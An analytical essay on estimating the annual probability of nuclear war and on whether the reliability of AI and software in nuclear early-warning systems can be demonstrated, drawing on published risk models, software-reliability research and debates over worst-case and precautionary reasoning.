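Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, could find no estimate of how often nuclear deterrence could be expected to fail, so he made one. In a summary published in May 2008, he put the probability of a full-scale nuclear war arising from a new crisis over Cuba, the only route he considered, at 0.02 to 0.5 per cent per year. His 2012 Stanford course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, sets out the steps.

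He counted three events in fifty years that could have started such a crisis: the placing of American missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat to blockade Cuba in the 1980s, and the American plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. That makes 6 per cent per year. One of the three led to a crisis, so he multiplied by a third. He took 10 to 50 per cent as the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same range for the chance that first use grows into full-scale war:

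0.06 × ⅓ × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.0002 to 0.005 per year.

Only the first two factors come from counting events, and someone else might have counted different ones. For the third, Hellman relied on what participants in the 1962 crisis had said. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about one in 100. Hellman discounted Bundy's figure because the Americans had not known about some of the Soviet nuclear weapons in and around Cuba. That was reasonable, but using Bundy's figure would make the low end of the result ten times lower. Hellman called his range a lower bound because it left out every crisis that did not involve Cuba, but it is a lower bound only if his four inputs are not too high.

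In the later chapter he replaced these steps with a cruder argument. He thought 10 per cent per year was too high, given 66 years without nuclear war. He thought 0.1 per cent was too low, because civilisation could then expect to last about a thousand years under present policies. That period would bring some fifteen crises like that of 1962, and he doubted civilisation would survive them all. He therefore settled on about 1 per cent, meaning anywhere from a third of a per cent to 3 per cent.

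The most detailed public model covers only false alarms. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) drew a fault tree for a launch by American or Russian leaders who wrongly believe they are under attack. In the preprint, which differs from the published article, they assumed that false alarms occur at random, at a constant average rate. They multiplied that rate by the probability that officers pass an alarm up to leaders and the probability that leaders respond by launching.

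Barrett and colleagues took the alarm rates from American records for 1977 to 1983, when officers held between 43 and 255 first-stage conferences a year to assess a possible missile, and either none or two a year at the next, more serious stage. They assumed that these rates had not changed in thirty years and that the Russian system was similar. They also assumed that in a crisis a single unresolved alarm could be enough to involve the leaders. To reflect the uncertainty, they gave most inputs a range and used a computer to calculate the result for 10,000 combinations.

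The median was 0.9 per cent per year and the mean 2 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. About half the risk came from periods without a crisis. When Barrett and colleagues assumed instead that leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis, the median fell to 0.3 per cent, with a range from 0.001 to 5 per cent.

The leaders' decision is the weakest input. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm, in Russia in 1995, that had led a leader of either country to consider an immediate nuclear response. For probabilities with so little data, they began by treating every value between zero and one as equally likely, then adjusted for the cases in which nothing happened. After *n* such cases, the average probability is 1/(*n* + 2), or one in three after a single harmless case. That figure depends more on the starting assumption than on knowledge of any leader.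 Barrett and colleagues warned that some of their inputs were probably too high for this reason, and that failures missing from the tree might still make the total too low.

Under this rule, lowering the rate of false alarms in the model also lowers the number of past alarms that officers have dismissed. That leaves less evidence of the officers' good judgement, so the estimated chance that an alarm reaches the leaders rises, which cancels part of the benefit of fewer false alarms. An AI system that prevented false alarms could therefore look less useful in the model than it would be in practice.

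Other researchers have asked people to estimate the overall probability directly. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The specialists' median was 5 per cent and the superforecasters' was 1 per cent. Spread evenly over 21 years, these come to about 0.24 and 0.05 per cent per year. In *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?*, Rethink Priorities combined historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters, and estimated the probability at about 1.1 per cent per year for any nuclear war and 0.38 per cent for one between the United States and Russia.

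A median can hide a lot of disagreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that in March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear strike on London in the following month. The highest estimate was 0.02 per cent, four million times the lowest.

Several of the estimates are close to 1 per cent, but they only weakly confirm one another. Hellman's figure covers a major nuclear war from any cause, while Barrett and colleagues counted only launches after false alarms. The estimates are also not independent, because Barrett and colleagues based their most likely rate of crises, one in fifty years, on Hellman's work. Hellman had obtained that rate by counting only the Cuban crisis.

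*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a National Academies committee report requested by the US Department of Defense, reviews the whole field. The committee concluded that past cases are too rare to provide much direct evidence about the probability of nuclear war, and that the scenarios are numerous and depend on one another. For instance, an accident can also mislead the other side. The committee advised analysts to include every class of scenario they can envision, because otherwise they will underestimate the risk, but this does not help with scenarios nobody has thought of. It also found that different methods suit different goals, so it did not recommend one for all purposes.

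### What a model of AI has to assume

Neither Hellman nor Barrett and colleagues modelled AI. Allison and Herzog (2025) did, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, but they studied a different nuclear danger, the risk that a state builds a weapon in secret. Their article is useful here because they state their assumptions openly.

Allison and Herzog gave the technologies that help a state hide a weapons programme a score of 20, and those that help others detect one a score of 50. The gap between the scores determines the chance of detection, which never falls below 10 per cent. In their model, AI raises the score for hiding at one of three speeds, with a doubling time of about three years, two years or seven months. They assumed that ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5 per cent chance per year of attempting a secret programme, which gives a total rate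 of 0.05 per year. For comparison, they calculated a historical rate of 0.11 by counting four secret programmes discovered since 1991, or 0.06 without the two that had begun earlier.

With these inputs, the probability of at least one undetected attempt in ten years is about 16 per cent at the slowest speed and 33 per cent at the fastest. Allison and Herzog then assumed that a large technical advantage would tempt more states to try, increasing the rate of attempts up to fourfold. At the fastest speed, this raised the probability from 33 to 76 per cent. This guess about politics changed the probability more than the whole range of assumptions about the speed of AI did.

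One of Allison and Herzog's sensitivity results also does not fit their equations. They reported that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 per cent halves the expected number of undetected attempts in the fastest scenarios. In the equations as printed, that number is proportional to one minus the minimum, so it should fall only from 0.90 to 0.85 of its ceiling, or by about 6 per cent. Mistakes in an assessment add uncertainty that its stated range does not include. Allison and Herzog meant their index to structure the analysis and clarify what depends on different policy choices, not to serve as a prediction.

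### Comparing designs when the total is doubtful

An estimate can show which of two designs is safer even if its absolute level is doubtful. In the event tree above, giving the operators their own data feed reduces the risk thirtyfold. That ratio stays the same whether leaders act on one false report in 100 or one in three, because the probability that they act multiplies the risk of both designs and cancels out. The tree also identifies the weakest safeguard. Halving the number of false reports would only halve the risk, so an engineer with a limited budget should separate the feeds first.

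Barrett and colleagues used their model to compare two measures: keeping missile submarines far enough from the other country's coast to give leaders more time to decide, and taking missiles off alert half of the time without the other side being able to tell when.

| Measure | Median risk per year if leaders may believe an alarm at any time | Median risk per year if they believe one only in a crisis |
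|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country moves its submarines | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both countries move their submarines | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| One country lowers its alert half of the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both countries lower their alert half of the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Moving the submarines does better under both assumptions, although the two columns differ threefold before any change. Barrett and colleagues also found that uncertainty about decision times strongly affected the result, while uncertainty about nuclear terrorism, which seemed very large, had little effect. Researchers can use this finding to see where better data would help most. The ranking still depends on the model, which leaves out, for example, a possibility that Barrett and colleagues raised themselves: a country could promise to keep its submarines away and then use them for a surprise attack.

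AI adds a further difficulty, because a new system may change the factor that is supposed to cancel out. The West Point cadets in Kahn and colleagues' experiment accepted wrong advice more often when they thought the AI was well tested. If a better warning system halves the number of false reports but makes leaders twice as likely to believe them, the risk is unchanged. An analyst who holds the leaders' probability constant would wrongly report that the risk had halved.

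Hellman thought that finding such weak points was at least as important as calculating the total risk. Concorde's tyres, for example, needed attention whatever the overall risk of a crash. Forecasters can help with this too. Participants in the survey by Williams and colleagues evaluated six policies and rated fail-safe reviews and crisis communication networks as the most promising ways to lower the risk, according to Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Webinar Recap*.

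### Whether a state could meet the limit

A cap depends on the level of the estimate, so a ranking is not enough. Barrett and colleagues' median estimate is 90,000 times the limit that Saltini and Pan gave as an example. Even the bottom of their lowest range, 0.001 per cent per year, is 100 times that limit. Either the American and Russian systems of 2013 failed the standard by a wide margin before anyone added AI, or the public estimates are much too high. Governments have better data on sensors and procedures than outside researchers do and could narrow the range, but they have no better record of how presidents respond to convincing false alarms.

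Saltini and Pan's general goal and their numerical limit can also give opposite answers. An AI system that reduced the risk of nuclear use from 0.9 to 0.5 per cent per year would satisfy the goal that AI should not make nuclear use more likely, yet the total risk would still be 50,000 times the limit. A system that added a risk of one in 1,000,000 per year would add ten times the permitted total, but the increase would be too small to detect in an estimate that ranges from 0.02 to 7 per cent. Comparing a particular AI system with the existing arrangement is the more practical way to decide whether to install it.

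There is no agreed way to choose the limit either. In his course handout, Hellman guessed that most people would not accept a yearly risk of nuclear war above one in 10,000, and that a majority would want it lower. A post on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) applied a criterion from a 1957 report by Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, and got about one in 200,000 for a full-scale war. Saltini and Pan's example is stricter than both, though it covers only accidental launch. It is also ten times stricter than the benchmark for a large release from a reactor, but a nuclear war could kill far more than ten times as many people as a reactor accident. If all nine nuclear-armed states only just met Saltini and Pan's limit, the chance of at least one accidental launch in a century would be about one in 11,000.

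Saltini and Pan preferred a numerical goal partly because rigid rules about AI are hard to verify. But a probability would be no easier for rivals to verify, because they would need to see sensor failure rates, exercise results and the points at which safeguards share data, all of which a state has good reason to hide.

Saltini and Pan conceded that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that the lowest probability they can reasonably achieve is still unacceptable. In their view, the effort would still be worthwhile because it would show that a promise of human control is inadequate. That conclusion follows if the assessment produces a credible figure that is too high. Without a credible figure, the assessment cannot show that human control leaves the risk above the limit, or that any other arrangement would bring it below.

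## The view that so small a probability cannot be demonstrated

A warning system could meet Saltini and Pan's limit of one accidental launch in 10,000,000 years without anyone being able to show that it does. People who doubt numerical limits for this reason don't necessarily think the danger is great. They argue that no obtainable evidence could distinguish a safe enough system from one a thousand times worse. The argument comes from engineers who assess safety-critical software, and most of it is more than thirty years old.

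Software fails because of design faults rather than wear, and a faulty program will fail every time the same circumstances recur. Engineers do not know which circumstances will trigger a fault or when they will arise, and a failure probability for software expresses that uncertainty.

### Two results from 1993

Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) how long it would take to measure a very small failure probability by running a system and waiting for it to fail. Their examples of life-critical computing included the arming of nuclear warheads. They used the kind of requirement that applies to aircraft controls, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. If failures occur at a constant average rate, the mean time to failure is ten hours divided by one billionth, or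 10 billion hours. Testing one unit would therefore take more than a million years, on average, to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 units at once would still take 114 years, and one failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate.

Testers could instead repair each fault they find and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six programs. For the first, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target and would take about 340,000 years to find the last one. In the most favourable case, finding the last fault would take 45,000 years.

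Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer may conclude from a failure-free record, a period in which the feared failure did not occur. Let λ be the average number of failures per year, which the observer does not know. For any given λ, the probability of no failure during a time *t* is e^(−λ*t*). An observer with no prior view treats every value of λ as equally credible. After a failure-free time *t*₀, high values have become less credible, because a system with a high failure rate would probably have failed by then. Each value now has a weight proportional to e^(−λ*t*₀), and the weights add up to one if the density is *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀). The observer then averages the chance of surviving a further time *t* over all values of λ:

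P(no failure in *t*, given none in *t*₀) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λ*t*) × *t*₀e^(−λ*t*₀) dλ = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for ten years without failing has an even chance of running for another ten. Its chance of failing within the next year is 1/(10 + 1), or about 9 per cent. An observer needs a record of about 10 million years without failure to put that chance at one in 10 million.

It is odd to treat every failure rate as equally credible, even that of a system that fails every second, and Littlewood and Strigini conceded that this was unrealistic. They also pointed out that classical statistics, which does not use prior beliefs, generally gives answers within a factor of ten of theirs. A difference of that size hardly matters when the record is hundreds of thousands of times too short.

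### What prior belief can supply

An engineer who has studied a system's design knows something about its reliability before testing, and that knowledge can replace some of the missing years. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much of it an observer would need. In their example, the system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and testers have seen it run for a thousand. One set of prior beliefs that leads to this conclusion gave the system a 46 per cent chance before the test, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

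The builder's reputation is one possible source of such a belief. Littlewood and Strigini assessed it with the rule that Barrett and colleagues used for leaders' decisions. Under that rule, a builder who has succeeded on ten projects out of ten still has a one in 12 chance of failing on the next. A project counts as a success only if the product reached the required reliability, which somebody would have had to demonstrate for each one.

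Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), found a more economical way to use expert belief. Their expert makes a single statement, such as being 99 per cent sure that a system fails less than once in 2,000 demands. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. In the worst case compatible with that statement, the remaining 1 per cent stands for a system that always fails. If *y* is the claimed failure probability and *x* the doubt about it, the probability of failure on the next demand can be as high as

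*x* + *y* − *xy* = 0.01 + 0.0005 − 0.000005 = 0.0105.

Almost all of this comes from the doubt. After only 50 failure-free demands, however, the worst case drops to 0.00057, because a system that always failed would have failed by then.

The same method helps with much smaller probabilities. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent sure that a system fails less than once in a billion demands. By Bishop and colleagues' formula, about 3.7 million failure-free demands would bring the worst-case probability of failure per demand down to two in a billion. Testing alone would take billions. But the expert needs a reason for being 99 per cent sure, and that reason cannot be a test long enough to show it, because such a test would take the very demands the method is meant to avoid.

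When a limit has to hold for decades, the prior belief that is most pessimistic about the next demand may also not be the most pessimistic about a long run of demands. Bishop and colleagues left this problem for later work. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) have since derived worst-case probabilities that software will continue to run without failure.

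### Why a second program helps less than expected

Engineers often build reliable systems by duplicating less reliable parts. Butler and Finelli considered a system in which three versions of a program vote on each answer, and each version fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system's failure probability is about one in 100 million per hour. If the versions do not fail independently, it could reach one in 100 per hour, a million times higher.

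Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with a missile defence problem in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the work with one another. Each program decided from simulated radar echoes whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more.

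Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two tests. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply only about 127 joint failures, roughly a tenth of the actual number.

Some of the programmers had made the same mistake. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which will be either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. These programmers forgot one of the two cases. The mistake made one program fail 231 times and a second program fail 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

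Programs can fail together even if they have no mistake in common. Littlewood and Strigini explained that some inputs are harder than others, so if one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Suppose, using invented figures, that one input in 100 is hard, and that each of two programs fails on a tenth of the hard inputs and none of the rest. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on the same input once in a million. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. For an early-warning system, the hard inputs might be unusual sunlight or a rocket launch from an unexpected place.

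Advocates of multi-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The programs were short, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the one with the most experience of real-time systems made some of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson claimed only that redundancy may give less protection than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Later experiments by other groups confirmed the dependence. Small changes in how teams work would probably not remove it, according to a model by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990).

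Testers also cannot measure the dependence between versions when joint failures are as rare as the rates that matter. Butler and Finelli imagined versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. Testers who took this as proof of independence would estimate the system's failure probability at three in 10 billion per hour, about 300 times too low.

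Independence is easier to defend for sensors than for software, because an infrared satellite and a radar work on different physical principles, whereas the programs that interpret their signals are written by people with similar training. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that interest in writing multiple versions of a program has nevertheless revived, because language models have made extra versions cheap. Versions written by a single model could well contain the same errors, so whether they fail independently needs to be tested.

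### What a proof covers

A mathematical proof makes long testing unnecessary because it covers every input at once. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of proving that a program produces a certain output only if two of its modules agree. In nuclear command, a similar proof might show that a switching program forwards a launch order only after two valid codes have arrived.

They saw two limits to such proofs. First, a proof may contain an error, whether a person or a program produced it. Better tools can reduce this danger, but in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their article, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Second, and more fundamentally, a proof concerns a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may not match the world. If a specification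 defines a missile as any object within a certain range of speed, heat and altitude, a program can follow it perfectly and still report an attack when something else fits the definition.

According to *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016), software that never fails in its intended use is possible if it is simple enough, but nobody can be certain of having it. Bishop and colleagues showed that even a moderate belief that a program is faultless lets an expert use a growing failure-free record to justify ever smaller failure probabilities. Without that belief, the expert can never claim a probability below the figure in the original statement, however long the record.

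This reasoning works for a code lock or a switch, whose designers can say exactly what it should do, but not for a program that has to judge whether a pattern of radar and infrared data indicates an attack.

### Fast tests for rare demands

The best reply to Butler and Finelli's conclusion is in their own article. The million years of testing applies to a system like a flight computer, which processes about ten inputs a second and could fail on any of them. A system that receives few inputs can have a higher failure probability on each one and still meet the same target. If testers can also run those inputs quickly, the testing time shrinks. Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time for such a system, using the same target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions and a tenth of a second per test.

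| Inputs in real use | Expected testing time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear warning system has to judge 100 suspicious events a year. A limit of one failure in 10,000,000 years then allows one failure in a billion events. Simulating a billion events at a tenth of a second each would take a little over three years on one machine. If the system judged all of them correctly, testers could be only about 63 per cent confident that it meets the limit. For 99 per cent confidence, they would need about 4.6 billion successes with no failures, which would take about 15 years on one machine or less than two months on 100.

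Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers could demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. So the claim that nobody could ever run enough tests is wrong for some systems.

Whether the view is wrong for nuclear warning depends partly on what counts as one test. If the system makes a new judgement every second, it has more than 30 million chances a year to fail, and the required testing time returns to about a million years. Testers can instead count each whole event as one test, but simulating an event from the first heat signal to the final assessment may take much longer than a tenth of a second. They also cannot speed up the people involved, and a billion 20-minute exercises with officers assessing the warning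 would take 38,000 years if held one after another. Testers can therefore use fast simulation to estimate the machine's probability in an event tree, but not the probabilities for officers and leaders.

The tests must also resemble what the system will encounter in use. Bishop and colleagues' calculation assumes that testers can always recognise a wrong answer and that each kind of input is as common in the tests as in reality. Testers can easily recognise a wrong answer in a simulation, because they know whether they included an attack. Matching the inputs to reality is very hard. Nobody has sensor data from a real nuclear attack and, as Hruby and Miller noted, there are few recordings of early-warning failures, so the people who write the simulation have to imagine both.

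Suppose the simulations leave out a kind of event that makes up one in a million real events, and the system always mistakes it for an attack. The failure probability is then a thousand times the permitted one, yet the system could still pass every simulated test. At 100 events a year, this kind would occur about once in 10,000 years, so the people who built the simulations would probably never have seen a case. An adversary who discovered the weakness could produce such an event deliberately.

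More runs of the same simulation do not reduce this doubt, and real operation reduces it only slowly. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simulation has missed something important, but is otherwise satisfied that the system meets the limit. By Bishop and colleagues' formula, 30 years without a failure, or 3,000 real events, would lower the worst-case probability of failure to about 1.2 in 10 million per event, which is still about 120 times the limit.

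Those 30 years would also pass without a nuclear attack. Peacetime operation is good evidence about false warnings in peacetime, because everyone soon learns that a reported missile has not arrived. It gives no direct evidence of how often the system would miss an attack, or how often the system would raise a false alarm during a conventional war, when real missiles are in the air and an enemy is jamming the sensors.

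### What learned models change

Engineers train a model when they cannot write a complete rule for telling missile tracks from everything else. Without such a rule, nobody can prove the model correct, because there is no specification to check it against.

The argument from possible perfection also fails. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a classifier that monitors an automated car and decides whether to intervene. They assumed that the classifier always has some remaining error, because training can only approximate the right rule from limited examples and imperfect sensors. Their example allows each type of failure to be as rare as one in a million billion classifications, so this assumption does not by itself prevent a classifier from meeting a strict limit.

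They used conservative Bayesian inference, extending the approach of Bishop and colleagues. Assessors state only the beliefs they can justify, and the method finds the starting belief, among those compatible with these statements, that leaves the least confidence after the data are included. In their example, the assessor begins 90 per cent confident that the classifier fails no more than about once in 9 billion classifications. Even then, by their formula, the assessor needs about 840 million failure-free classifications to become 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in a billion. Someone relying on the test alone would need about three billion.

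A single failure can reduce the conservative confidence to zero. A classifier can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. Suppose the assessor has assumed a minimum for the overall failure rate but none for each type of failure, and the classifier then raises one false alarm. A determined sceptic could argue that a good classifier would fail only by missing dangers, so the false alarm proves this one is bad. No amount of later success can then restore confidence. If the assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure, confidence can recover.

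Salako and Muhammad found that a log recording failures without their type can make a classifier look safer than it is, even if the assessor uses the log cautiously. In nuclear warning, false alarms and missed attacks have opposite consequences, so a log that only counted errors would not be enough to estimate the danger of either.

Their calculation also assumes stable conditions. They counted classifications only within a narrow setting, such as a dry city street by day at a certain speed. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing machine-learned components, similarly estimates a separate failure probability for each situation instead of one overall rate. A warning system's failure rate could differ enormously between peace and crisis. To use invented figures, suppose a model fails once in a billion peacetime events and once in 1,000 crisis events, and that one event in 10,000 falls in a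 crisis. The overall failure rate is about one in 10 million, and almost all the failures come in crises, for which there is the least data. Crisis inputs are also the most likely to differ from the training examples, and leaders are most likely to believe an alarm during a crisis.

Frequent retraining also undermines the operating record, because the record comes from a different system than the new model. Littlewood and Strigini warned that even a repair to ordinary software can introduce a new fault of any size, and that only long operation can show that it has not. Testers could repeat a simulation after each update, with 1,000 machines running 4.6 billion tests in about five days, but they could not repeat 30 years of real events. Salako and Muhammad cited recent methods for carrying evidence over from one version to the next, some of which require the assessor to justify assuming that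 the change was an improvement. That is difficult for a retrained model, which may do better on most inputs and worse on a few that nobody has tested.

### Asking less of the software

Butler and Finelli saw two options and liked neither. Engineers could accept a failure rate high enough to measure, or they could give up measuring. Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. They cited British guidance for nuclear power stations, which barred safety analyses from assuming that critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

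According to Bishop and colleagues, the software-based protection system at the British reactor Sizewell B, for example, was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. The reactor also had a separate, simpler protection system built in hardware, for which a stronger claim was possible. Because of this second system, the regulators could accept one failure in 1,000 demands for the software, and extensive tests later supported that figure with high confidence.

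If a warning system met the same standard, handled 100 events a year and failed only by raising false alarms, it would produce a false report about once every ten years. To keep accidental launches to at most one in 10,000,000 years, the other safeguards would have to stop all but one in a million of those reports. The other safeguard at Sizewell was a simple machine, but in nuclear command the safeguards are largely other sensors, officers and a head of state. No one has measured how often they would all accept the same convincing mistake. A government could rely less on them by refusing to launch until a nuclear explosion had confirmed the attack, but it would risk losing some of its forces first.

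Standards for aircraft software called for good development practice without a numerical demonstration of reliability, and some engineers defended them by citing Littlewood and Strigini's argument that such small failure probabilities cannot be measured. Littlewood and Strigini rejected this use of their work, because good practice does not guarantee extreme reliability and there was little hard evidence of how much it helps. They argued that a government that deploys a system whose safety it cannot demonstrate is making a political decision about acceptable risk, and should not stretch the technical evidence to justify it.

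## Two opposed views on whether the worst case should decide

A government that cannot show that a new warning system is safe still has to decide whether to install it. Refusing means keeping the old system, which has its own dangers. Advocates of precaution would let the worst case decide when the loss would be irreversible. Their critics first want to know how likely that case is and what the government would have to give up to avoid it.

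### Choosing by the worst outcome

The American sociologist Lee Clarke defended a mild form of worst-case thinking in *Worst Cases* (2005). He objected that people equate reasoning about probabilities with reason, and so think it irrational to worry about unlikely disasters. He wanted them to consider consequences too, such as those of a six-month power grid failure. In *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he called this "possibilistic" thinking and said that it should balance the probabilistic kind. He thought airline passengers could reasonably worry about both the probability of a crash, which they know is very unlikely, and what they know happens if an aircraft gets into serious trouble at 30,000 feet.

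He also pointed to life insurance, which people buy even though they will probably not die that day. This example supports taking the worst case seriously, but the odds still matter. Insurers set the premium from mortality statistics, and a buyer who cared only about consequences would pay any price. Clarke's example of Hurricane Katrina concerns preparation. He said that the flooding of New Orleans was predictable and engineers knew how to prevent it, but officials had failed to imagine it. In nuclear command, planners who followed his advice would ask what happens after a false warning has passed every safeguard, even if they thought that very unlikely. They might check, for instance, whether the leaders on both sides could still reach each other.

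The maximin rule goes further and leaves out probabilities. The decision-maker picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrated the rule in a 2006 essay, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discussed in *‘We simply do not know’* (2024). In the example, you will either receive $100 or be shot if you choose option A, and either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist if you choose option B. Under maximin, you would pick B. Sunstein noted that A might be the better choice if the chance of being shot were one in ten million and B almost always led to the slap. The rule is therefore most attractive when no such figures exist.

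John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, named three conditions that make it plausible: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little for any gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. He considered maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances and thought it worked best when all three conditions held to a high degree.

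Gardiner used these conditions to define a precautionary principle. Under such a principle, a serious threat can justify protective measures before anyone has proved that it will happen. In Gardiner's version, people should take precautions against the worst case when Rawls's three conditions hold and the threat is realistic. According to Hopster, all scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree that the threat must be realistic.

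Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops fitted the principle well, and the philosopher Jon Elster had made a similar argument about nuclear power. Sunstein remarked that the crop and nuclear examples now look badly out of date. This suggests that people can easily misjudge whether the principle's conditions hold, though it does not refute the principle.

AI in nuclear command meets the first condition at least partly, since published estimates of the risk of nuclear war differ by orders of magnitude. Whether it meets the second depends on what the AI is for. A headquarters would lose little by giving up software that drafts plans faster. But software that recognises faulty sensors lowers the chance of nuclear war, a gain everyone cares about. The third condition is hard to apply because nuclear war is the worst outcome with or without the AI. Gardiner's principle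 is therefore a clear reason to reject AI that is merely convenient, but it is little help in deciding whether to use AI that might prevent a false alarm.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* also describes different reasons for giving the worst case extra weight. Someone averse to ambiguity cannot settle on a precise probability, so they decide as if the unfavourable values were true. Someone averse to risk gives bad scenarios more weight even when their probabilities are known. Good data on a classifier, a model that sorts signals into categories such as "missile" and "not a missile", could therefore satisfy a leader who is averse to ambiguity, while one who is averse to risk might still refuse a well-established one-in-10,000 chance of the worst case.

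Precaution may not reduce to any single rule. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) challenges Gardiner with examples from navigation, where people take precautions through several practices that no one can rank from weak to strong. Nuclear command also uses several kinds of precaution, such as dual phenomenology, the two-person rule and bombers that can turn back. Each is useful whether or not a government accepts maximin.

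### What a focus on the worst case leaves out

Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that when an outcome arouses strong emotions, people attend to how bad it is and largely ignore how likely it is. His main evidence was an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of receiving a painful electric shock. When the chance rose from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, the median payment rose from $1 to $18 for the loss of money, but only from $7 to $10 for the shock.

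Sunstein ran a similar test with 83 law students, asking what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk of either one in 1,000,000 or one in 100,000 from arsenic in drinking water. Students who read a plain description would pay an average of $71 to eliminate the lower risk and $194 to eliminate the higher one. Those who read a gruesome description of the cancer would pay $133 and $241, a proportionally smaller increase. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so the experiment only weakly supports his thesis. Other studies he cited found larger effects. In one, outrage about a hazard changed people's reactions almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk.

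These participants mostly answered hypothetical questions, and the experimenters told them the probabilities. A government considering AI for early warning has no such figures. Sunstein noted that people who cannot assign probabilities might do well to focus on the worst case. The experiments are more relevant to how people use an estimate once they have one. In a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues, people would on average pay the same insurance premium for risks of one in 100,000, one in 1,000,000 and one in 10,000,000. If voters and legislators react like this, they may not notice whether a state meets Saltini and Pan's proposed limit or misses it by a factor of 100.

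People also value certainty. They will pay much more to reduce a risk from 1 per cent to zero than from 4 per cent to 3, though both cut the risk by one percentage point. This may partly explain the appeal of ruling out machine-ordered launch. A measure that halved the number of false warnings might prevent more wars but attract less support, because some false warnings would remain.

The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher. In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe* (2010), he wrote that worst-case thinking means imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He complained that it weighs the risks of a decision but ignores the benefits. In *Nightmare Scenario* (2012), Evans gave the example of the "1% doctrine" that Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly advocated, under which the government should treat a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic attack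 as a certainty.

This doctrine would be disastrous in a missile warning centre. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 alarms of a certain kind signals a real attack. A president who treated every such alarm as real and launched his missiles would be starting a nuclear war over a false alarm 99 times out of 100. He would launch to avoid a real worst case, losing his forces before he could use them. Clarke's advice to balance the two kinds of thinking would not lead to this, but a rule based only on the danger of waiting could.

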